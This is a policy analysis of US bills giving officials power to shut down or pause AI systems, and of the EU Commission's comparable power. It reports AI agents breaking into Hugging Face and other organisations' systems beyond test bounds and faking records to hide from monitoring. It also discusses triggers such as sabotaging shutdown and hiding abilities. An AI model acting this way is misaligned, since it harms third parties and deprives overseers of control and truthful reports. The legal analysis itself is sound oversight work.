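On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, members of the House introduced two bills that would let a cabinet secretary order a company to stop running an AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give that power to the homeland security secretary. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give it to the commerce secretary, who could also stop a company from training a model or using it internally. Neither bill had become law by early December. The European Commission has had a similar legal power since 2 August 2026.

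Some legislators who reject a pause favor emergency orders, probably because an order affects one developer and lets the others continue. In October Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who led the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws, said a global pause would be hard to enforce and could leave the United States behind China, according to MeriTalk. But he wanted developers to have a kill switch for any system that "goes rogue". Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, took the same view. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in January, when he will join the House Democratic leadership, Broadband Breakfast reports.

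### The AI Kill Switch Act, step by step

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would apply to any company that runs an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power at U.S. cloud prices, offers that system to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions and require covered companies to be able to cut off users and shut down their systems.

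An emergency would then go through seven steps:

1. The trigger is a "covered incident", and there are four kinds. The system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down; it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage; it hides an ability, intention or action from the software monitoring it; or it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.
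2. The company reports the incident to the department within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
3. The secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred.
4. The secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, who have no veto.
5. The secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident. This could mean suspending one account, slowing the system or shutting it down completely. The company must keep the model's weights and activity records, warn users and confirm that it has obeyed, and officials then check.
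6. A company that defies the order faces a fine of up to $20 million a day, after a hearing. The maximum for other violations is $2 million a day.
7. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

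The secretary could not act on a warning alone, because the third step requires an incident that has already happened. The sponsors' press release, quoted in PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, says the power covers systems that can cause "catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower because it requires an actual incident, but it is also broader because three of the four kinds of incident need not harm anyone.

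Like the fine in the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, this one would burden the smallest covered companies most. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to pay $20 million for a while. But the department could also ask the attorney general to sue, and a company that disobeyed a court order would face much more serious consequences.

The revenue test leaves a gap. The bill would not cover a company that trained the most powerful model in the world but used it only for its own research and earned nothing from it, unless the company also sold an older system that met both tests. The department could close the gap by changing the definition, but Congress would do better to write internal use into the law.

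### Whether the bill would have covered the July breach

Broadband Breakfast gives two reasons to doubt that the AI Kill Switch Act would have applied to the Hugging Face breach. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and the breach began in a test. The article also says the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and one of the two models involved was unreleased.

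The second reason is weaker than it looks. The bill applies the revenue and availability tests to the company, and it defines a covered system only by the cost of the computing power. OpenAI would almost certainly have met those tests through an older product, so an order could apparently have covered any of its systems that cost enough to develop, including one it had never released.

The testing exclusion is a more serious obstacle. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the agents had left that environment when they attacked another company's computers. On that reading, the exclusion no longer protected OpenAI. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the agents were still working on the task it had set them.

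If the exclusion did not apply, the secretary could have relied on the agents' concealment, since investigators found that the agents had faked records to avoid detection. The secretary would have had more trouble showing that they pursued an unintended goal. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI said the test prompted its models to pursue "advanced exploitation", so the company could argue that it had intended the goal and that only the choice of target was wrong.

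The bill therefore probably could have covered the breach, but the department would have had to win an argument about what two undefined words mean. Congress could settle the matter by ending the exclusion as soon as a system acts on computers whose owners have not agreed to the test. The bill fits the breach poorly because it was written before Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July; the sponsors' copy is stamped 13 July.

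The 15-day deadline would also have been too slow. If OpenAI became aware of the incident when its security systems raised an alert on 27 June, its report would have been due on 12 July. If it became aware only at the second alert, on 5 July, the report would have been due on 20 July, after Hugging Face had told the public.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) and the office of its lead sponsor, Rep. Jay Obernolte. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives June, which is probably the date of the broader draft from which the bill grew. Roll Call reported on that draft on 4 June.

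The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that, in a single incident, the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The risk would have to come from the model helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

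The secretary could first issue a provisional order, lasting at most 45 days, on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too close to allow it. To continue the restriction, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written reasons. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.

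Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to apply for a hearing, at which the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the developer applies on the last day, the secretary has until 10 April to decide. The provisional order expires on 15 April, and a final order issued that day could keep the model switched off until 14 July.

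During the first 45 days, no court could review the evidence. The developer could sue only on constitutional grounds, or wait for a final order and challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no judge would rule on whether the danger was real. The AI Kill Switch Act would let a company go to court at once but would set no end date for its orders.

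Defying a FRONTIER Act order could cost up to $10 million a day, half the maximum in the other bill, but anyone who wilfully broke the order could also go to prison for up to ten years. The order would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not escape the order by slightly changing the model and renaming it.

This bill fits the July breach better in one respect, because it covers internal use and its emergency power has no exclusion for testing. But to use that power, the secretary would have had to find that OpenAI's agents might soon cause mass casualties or $1 billion of damage. The break-in at Hugging Face does not prove that by itself. Hundreds of agents attacking together might have supported such a finding, but outsiders knew almost nothing about the agents at the time.

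The bill's reporting rules would have helped with that. A developer would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred, and losing control of a model counts even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, interprets this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. If the alert of 27 June gave OpenAI enough information, OpenAI would have had to tell the Commerce Department by 30 June. The post objects that the government would then know a great deal but could act only on very large dangers.

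The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Outside verification matters because a developer has a strong financial reason to judge its own model safe.

Trahan's November revision of the bill may leave this power unchanged. Neither Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) nor the November roundup by Lau and colleagues mentions changes to the emergency order, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

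### The power the European Commission already has

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the Commission request that a company restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a Europe-wide danger. Officials can first hold talks with the company, and the Commission can accept binding commitments instead of restricting the model.

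The European Commission can fine a company that refuses its request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, that could be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the maximum fine for defying an order under the AI Kill Switch Act. The duties on new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see how the power works in practice.

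| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill | Bill | Law |
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary | European Commission |
| Main condition | An incident has occurred | A catastrophe is imminent | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Unreleased models | Probably, if the company sells another covered system | Yes | Mostly outside the law |
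| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | None fixed |
| Maximum fine for defiance | $20 million a day | $10 million a day | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |

The Commission's power is the weakest of the three powers against a danger inside a laboratory, because the AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. An American company could also comply by withdrawing a model from Europe while still running it at home. That would protect Europeans from some misuse of the model, but not from an agent that attacked European computers from a server in Texas.

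### Finding out in time

A shutdown power only helps if officials learn of the danger in time. FindLaw asks how anyone will know what a model can do if models become good at hiding their abilities. The AI Kill Switch Act treats concealment as a reason for an order, but someone would have to discover the concealment first.

The July breach partly answers this objection, because OpenAI received two alerts and let the tests continue. A duty to tell the government within three days would have given someone outside the company a chance to intervene. That duty would not help if a model hid its activity completely. In that case, officials would need independent testers with access to the model during development.

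Congress could also combine the triggers of the AI Kill Switch Act, which lets officials act after a small incident, and the FRONTIER Act, which lets them act before an enormous one happens. Under the combined law, a secretary could respond to minor incidents with limited restrictions, such as cutting an agent off from the internet, and reserve a full shutdown for more serious dangers.

### Misuse by officials

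An official who can switch off a company's main product can also threaten to do so for political reasons. The AI Kill Switch Act gives too little protection against such threats. It requires the secretary to report to Congress on each order but sets no deadline, and it gives the company no express right to written reasons. Its definition of lost control is also nearly as broad as the one in S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill. A coding agent that changed one of its own permissions without approval could meet that definition, and the only remaining limit on a shutdown order would be the rule that it must be proportionate.

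Supporters can reply that the government already restricts models, with fewer rules. In June, the Trump administration used export controls against two Anthropic models without any procedure designed for the purpose. The FRONTIER Act would make its own process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other restriction imposed mainly for that reason. But an administration could get around this clause by saying it was acting to keep the technology away from foreign rivals.

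An official might also refuse to act. Both bills say the secretary "may" issue an order, and a secretary whose president wants American companies to move faster has good reason to wait. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other federal official could then step in on the same ground. That act is still the safer model for a law because it sets time limits and requires written reasons. Congress should add early review by a judge, because 45 days is a long time to close a business on evidence that no court has seen.

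### Whether a shutdown would work

If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can stop it easily, in technical terms, by cutting off users and switching off the servers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could presumably have stopped them this way, wherever they had left their messages. But a supporter of the AI Kill Switch Act quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu points out that "no law guarantees" that the largest developers can do this.

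The power to shut down an AI system is much weaker once copies exist elsewhere. A developer cannot recall model weights it has published, and thieves will ignore a shutdown order. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a system through a hosted service or similar means, so it might not apply to a company that only publishes weights. These limits are a reason to act while the developer still has the only copy.

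Companies would also need to practice shutting down their AI systems. The bill requires them to maintain the ability to do so but not to rehearse it, and the department's voluntary standards on how to do it could come 90 days after the compulsory rules. A yearly drill would cost little and would show whether the shutdown procedure works.

A successful shutdown could itself do harm because other businesses depend on the same models, a concern raised in TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act calls for the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, and suggests moving users to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version helps only if it doesn't have the same fault, so a hospital or power company that relies on AI would be wise to have a second supplier.

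## The bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI

Unlike an emergency order, which stops one system after officials decide it is dangerous, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop a whole class of systems in advance and let developers continue only with the government's approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

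Sanders had already proposed a halt to building data centres. To explain why he now wanted to restrict the models themselves, his office cited the July breach at Hugging Face and incidents involving two of OpenAI's competitors. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations' systems during outside evaluations, and a Meta model had hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

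According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, all three companies had promised to stop if their technology outpaced their safeguards. Sanders and Casar presented the bill as a way to hold them to that promise. But the promise left the companies to judge when the danger was too great, and the bill would stop them regardless of their judgment.

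Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. (MeriTalk gives the date of introduction as 3 September, which is when the bill was announced.) The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. On 4 November, the day after Democrats won both chambers, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original House sponsor, called for the pause and the ban to be at the top of her party's agenda "on day 1".

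Sanders made the same case on the Senate floor on 2 December, when he called AI a national emergency. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he spoke after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was halting development of its most advanced models for fear that people could lose control of them. Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January.

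Sanders said in his Senate speech that an OpenAI agent had hacked Australia's health care system, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*. Dickinson Wright describes the target more narrowly, as a government website containing health information.

### Two rules, one temporary and one permanent

The bill's pause covers AI systems based on how much computing power developers used to train them, while its ban covers systems based on what they can do once finished. The fullest descriptions of the bill's wording come from The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* and HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, both published in Hong Kong.

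| | Pause | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | Superintelligence, and systems with listed "precursor" abilities |
| What it forbids | Training, modifying or fine-tuning them; deploying any that are not yet released | Developing, deploying, owning or funding them |
| When it ends | When a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has made its safety rules | Only if Congress repeals it |
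| What follows | Advanced models need official approval | Officials supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of superintelligence |

If a company had one large model on sale, a second finished but unreleased, and a third still in training when the pause began, it could keep selling the first but not change it. It could not release the second and would have to stop training the third. It could still train a new model using fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The permanent ban might apply to any of the four, including the small one, if testers found that it had a forbidden ability.

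### What the compute threshold would cover

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that xAI used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ to train Grok-3, released in February 2025. The Sanders-Casar threshold would cover both models, while a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover only Grok-3.

| Measure | Threshold | GPT-4 | Grok-3 | What the threshold triggers |
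|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | 10²⁵ | Above | Above | The pause |
| EU AI Act (law) | 10²⁵ | Above | Above | Extra safety duties |
| S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal (bill) | 10²⁶ | Below | Above | Government testing |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10²⁶ | Below | Above | Possible emergency orders |
| SB 53, California (law) | 10²⁶ | Below | Above | Publication of safety information |

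GPT-4's status is less certain than it appears in the table, because its estimate is only about twice the lower threshold and OpenAI has not published the true figure. The estimate for Grok-3 is 46 times the lower threshold and 4.6 times the higher one, so even a large error would not change its status.

The bill therefore combines the lowest threshold in the table with by far the harshest consequence. A low threshold is workable in the European Union because companies that exceed it have to do more safety work but may continue, whereas the pause would make them stop. Kumar and Manning forecast that more than twice as many models will pass 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028 as will pass 10²⁶. The higher threshold would still cover the models that worry Sanders most, and would leave many more businesses alone.

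### Fine-tuning an older model

The rule on fine-tuning would affect many people who have never trained a frontier model. Suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune a model like GPT-4 to summarise patients' records, using 10²¹ operations, or one twenty-thousandth of the computing power needed to train GPT-4. The hospital would have to wait for the pause to end, because the model is a covered system. But a start-up could legally train a new model from scratch with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and if methods had improved enough since 2023, that model could be more capable than the one the hospital wanted to fine-tune.

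Officials would also struggle to enforce the rule. Meta reported training its largest Llama 3.1 model with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and anyone can download that model's weights. A person with a few rented chips could fine-tune a copy without telling Meta or the government.

The pause could also keep companies from fixing safety flaws in released models. If a company found that users could trick its model into explaining how to make a poison, it would usually train the model further, but the pause forbids companies to modify covered systems. The new department could presumably supervise repairs once it existed, but the pause applies while the department is being built. The bill needs an exception for security fixes.

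California's vetoed SB 1047 avoided the hospital's problem by covering a fine-tuned version only if the fine-tuning itself exceeded a high compute threshold. Sanders and Casar could add the same rule to their bill without weakening the pause on frontier development.

### How the pause would end, and what would follow

The pause has no fixed length. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of the November 2002 law that created it, but it was mostly assembled from existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to hire specialists whom AI companies can pay far more. It would then have to write rules, and federal agencies normally take a year or more to propose a major rule, collect comments and publish the final version. Two years seems a reasonable guess for both the hiring and the rules.

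"Fully staffed" is also a strange condition for a law, because large agencies nearly always have vacancies. Congress could prolong the pause by denying the department enough money to hire staff. A president who supported the pause could leave senior jobs empty, and senators who supported it could delay confirming nominees.

A president who disliked the pause could end it early by choosing a secretary who would write weak rules quickly. The secretary would also adjust the compute threshold every year, and raising it to 10²⁷ would exempt both GPT-4 and Grok-3. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill guards against this by requiring Congress to approve any change in the definition of covered models. Sanders and Casar would do better to set an end date that Congress could extend, and to specify which rules the department must finish first.

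After the pause, companies would work under a licensing system. A developer would have to submit its plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing the model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The system would be much stronger than the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, and close to the licences that Gary Marcus proposed to senators in May 2023.

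### What counts as superintelligence

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between the bill's announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from 3 September, covers any AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their 23 September release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".

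If Brockman was right that Astra equals human reasoning, the first definition would have made it illegal, but the revised definition would not, because it covers only AI that exceeds people. The revised definition is also closer to what most people mean by superintelligence.

The bill still doesn't specify which humans a model must outperform to count as superintelligent. Leading models already know more than an average adult about most academic subjects, so a prosecutor using that standard might argue that companies already sell superintelligence. The argument is much weaker if models are compared with the best specialist in each field. Congress should specify the comparison group and who will measure models against it.

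A system also meets the definition if it is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Nobody can test for this directly. Testers can check whether a model helps with part of such a plan, such as designing a virus, but whether the plan would succeed depends on what the model has access to and how people respond. Meeting either part of the definition is enough under this bill, whereas the Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires a system to combine several traits to count as superintelligence.

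### The precursor abilities

The rule on precursor abilities is more likely to affect companies soon. HK01 lists four of them: recursive self-improvement, evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Roll Call adds deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions. The Standard and Tom's Guide describe the rule as a restriction on such systems, while HK01 and Roll Call call it a ban.

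By the sponsors' own account, existing models may already violate the bill. In their September release, they argue that AI models can get around restrictions to do three things the bill lists: hack into computers, create viruses never seen before, and automate research to build smarter AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and almost any chatbot can deceive a person if asked to write a convincing lie.

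Tom's Guide tells users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that they have no immediate reason to worry about losing access, which is true while the bill remains in committee. It also notes that the bill would not automatically ban every existing chatbot. How many would stay available depends on how much deception or hacking skill counts as a precursor, and on whether a company may keep selling a model while it removes the ability.

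Removing an ability from a model is also hard. Developers usually train models to refuse certain requests, but the underlying knowledge remains, and users often find ways around the refusals. Some of these abilities are useful, since a model that can find a way into a computer can help the owner fix the weakness. A workable rule would measure how much a model adds to what a skilled person could already do, and would set a limit before anyone faced prison for exceeding it.

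### Recursive self-improvement

Casar said the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". This is the most ambitious item on the list, because developers already use AI to write code and run experiments. A law has to draw a line between helping a researcher, such as by correcting a training program, and nearly taking over development, as when a company lets agents design, train and test the next model with nobody checking them. "Capacity" is a poor basis for that line because the same model can do both, and the difference is how much the company lets it do alone.

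The disclosures and audits that Lori Trahan proposed in November for the FRONTIER Act would be a milder approach. Auditors could see how much of the work people still control, and Congress could use their findings to write a precise limit. But a company could disclose that its AI was building a more powerful successor and then let it continue.

Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, called on 23 September for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call. Recursive self-improvement would be especially difficult to inspect, because an inspector can count the chips in a building but cannot easily see from outside whether people or AI agents are directing the research. An American rule on audits would at least give negotiators a tested method to offer.

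### Prison, dissolution and forfeiture

The most serious penalty for individuals is 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It would apply to people who recklessly broke certain provisions, including, according to Tom's Guide, company decision-makers and individuals with no connection to a company. HK01 reports that employees who did not make the decisions would instead face a ten-year ban from the industry.

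A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The company could also forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected to the violation.

These penalties avoid the main weakness of the testing bill's fine, which a rich company might simply pay. But they may be too severe for officials to use. Dissolving a company the size of Google over one training run would take email and search away from people who had nothing to do with it. Prosecutors and judges would look for reasons to avoid that, and a company that expected this might take the risk. The threat to imprison executives is more believable. Congress could add a large fine tied to revenue for cases in between.

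### Whether the Constitution allows it

Congress would rely mainly on its power to regulate interstate commerce. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that people grew at home for their own use, because home growing could undermine the national ban. Regulating a company that trains models on imported chips and sells those models in every state is much easier to justify. The Court has limited this power, for example in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), when it struck down a ban on carrying guns near schools because carrying a gun there was not an economic activity. It would be difficult to argue that developing frontier AI is not an economic activity.

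Developers would have a better argument under the First Amendment, since courts have treated computer code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court protected encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law behind the order targeted what the program did. Such a law must serve an important interest and not restrict much more speech than it needs to.

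The argument is weaker for model weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that people generally do not use weights to communicate with one another. Scholars disagree more about a model's answers. Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that the answers are not the developer's speech, because the developer does not choose them. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the Constitution often protects the answers, partly because people have a right to read them.

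Even if Volokh and his co-authors are right, a limit on training frontier models would probably survive a court challenge. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would close TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the law affected speech, and accepted the government's national security reasons. The bar on fine-tuning older models is harder to defend, because it would stop a novelist from adapting a three-year-old model and do very little for national security.

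Judges might also strike down the approval system if they treated the release of a model as speech. Courts are deeply suspicious of any rule that makes people get permission before they speak, and in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and allow prompt review by a judge. Short deadlines and fast appeals would protect the bill against this objection and make it fairer.

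Companies would also demand compensation, because the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. The pause itself looks fairly safe from such claims, because the Supreme Court held in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A pause that lasted much longer because the department had vacancies would be easier to challenge in court.

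Destroying a model is a more serious interference, and a developer could point out that the Court treats trade secrets as property. But in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Court let Virginia cut down cedar trees without paying for their value. The cedars looked healthy but carried a disease of apple trees, and the Court held that the state could choose to save the orchards. A court that believed a system threatened many lives would probably reason the same way. The government's case would be much weaker if it kept the weights for its own use, since in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Court required it to pay for raisins it took from farmers.

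The most serious constitutional problem is vagueness. A criminal law has to tell people what it forbids, and in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because it required judges to imagine a typical version of a crime and guess how risky it was. Under this bill, a jury might have to decide whether a system was capable of disempowering humanity. No system has ever done so, and experts cannot measure whether one could.

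Supporters can partly answer the vagueness objection by citing *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), in which the Court acknowledged that a law is less likely to be unfairly vague if it punishes only people with a guilty state of mind, or if a business can ask officials what the law means. The bill's recklessness requirement helps with the first point and its approval system with the second. Congress could remove most of the remaining doubt by reserving prison for people who exceeded the compute threshold without permission or disobeyed a written order about a particular system, because prosecutors would then seldom have to prove that something was superintelligent.

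### Supporters, critics and Republicans

Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrict. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the current path. A handful of signatures is too few to tell how common such concern is inside these companies.

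The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, did not endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Earlier that month he had called for an enforceable agreement on AI between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry sets its own safety limits according to how much risk it is willing to accept. That is a good argument against voluntary promises, but it does not answer the objection, since a critic could want binding rules in every country at once. A better answer is in the bill itself, which would direct the AI department to work with the State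 Department on agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere. The bill would also use export controls to put pressure on other countries, but the American pause would begin without waiting for them.

President Trump is the bill's most powerful opponent. The week Sanders introduced it, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and repeated his opposition to what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. The Standard notes that his Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing of new models before release. An act of Congress would override that order, but Trump could veto the act before it became law.

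In their announcements, the sponsors of Sanders's bill name no Republican legislator who supports it, although Republicans have reportedly joined the campaign to slow AI. According to Fortune, Sanders attended a conference in September alongside Republicans, including Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser. Bannon has no vote in Congress, and appearing with Sanders does not amount to endorsing his bill. Among Republican legislators, Josh Hawley wants compulsory testing and legal liability, and Nathaniel Moran co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, but neither proposal would pause a class of systems.

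Even if the entire new Senate majority supported the bill, it would need Republican votes in January to invoke cloture and to override a veto. Hawley is probably the Republican senator most willing to punish AI companies, but even he is unsure whether AI threatens humanity's existence.

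## The Senate's search for a bipartisan bill, September to December 2026

While Bernie Sanders was preparing his ban on superintelligence, three senators were negotiating a milder, bipartisan bill. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, announced in September that he was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune of South Dakota, the majority leader. Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on an unpublished draft. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered the bill the most likely route to a law that year.

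On 29 September, weeks into the talks, Cruz and Klobuchar were reported to be at a standstill. The same day, Cruz blocked another senator's bill on the Senate floor, and President Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with AI companies at the White House.

### What the draft would have done

Most of what the public knows about the draft comes from Senate aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters anonymously. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the first of these reports. Under the draft as reported, developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court.

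A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products.

The duty of care resembles the "reasonable care" rule in California's vetoed SB 1047. It lets a company choose its own precautions, but Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable, so a developer might not learn that its precautions were inadequate until an official or judge said so. The power to block a release is much stronger, and the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill contains no similar power.

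The negotiators had not settled what role the courts would play. If the government had to persuade a judge before blocking a model, the developer could sell it while the case went on. If the developer had to sue afterwards, the model would stay off the market during the case, and a developer whose model was wrongly blocked could lose months of sales.

It is also unclear which dangers the draft covered. Cruz described it as a bill on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Read strictly, that excludes hacking and loss of control, the two dangers seen in the July breach at Hugging Face. The aides spoke of catastrophic risks more generally, so the draft may have covered more than he described.

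Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat behind the bill on National Security Agency testing, was reviewing the text and did not endorse it. In Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, he called it well-intentioned but said much of it was about reporting incidents after they happened. That description is hard to reconcile with a power to block releases. He may have seen a version in which that power was weak or missing, since the senators were still arguing over it.

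### Why the talks stalled

The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts. OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups feared the result would let the industry police itself, according to Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*.

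The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the risks. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, opposed this if the federal standard was too weak. She had given feedback but was not part of the negotiations, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Cruz could have sent a bill to the floor with only Republican votes, but he would have needed Democrats for cloture.

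Republican leaders were not pushing hard for a bill either. Thune told reporters that the bill was the "right approach" but wondered whether it would win support. His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, saw no solution that was likely to get a vote. Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch on 15 September, a few days after the heads of the leading AI companies had called for a slowdown. Trump had said the day before the lunch that the government already had enough power over these companies, which Reuters took as a hint that he would not sign a bill with new rules.

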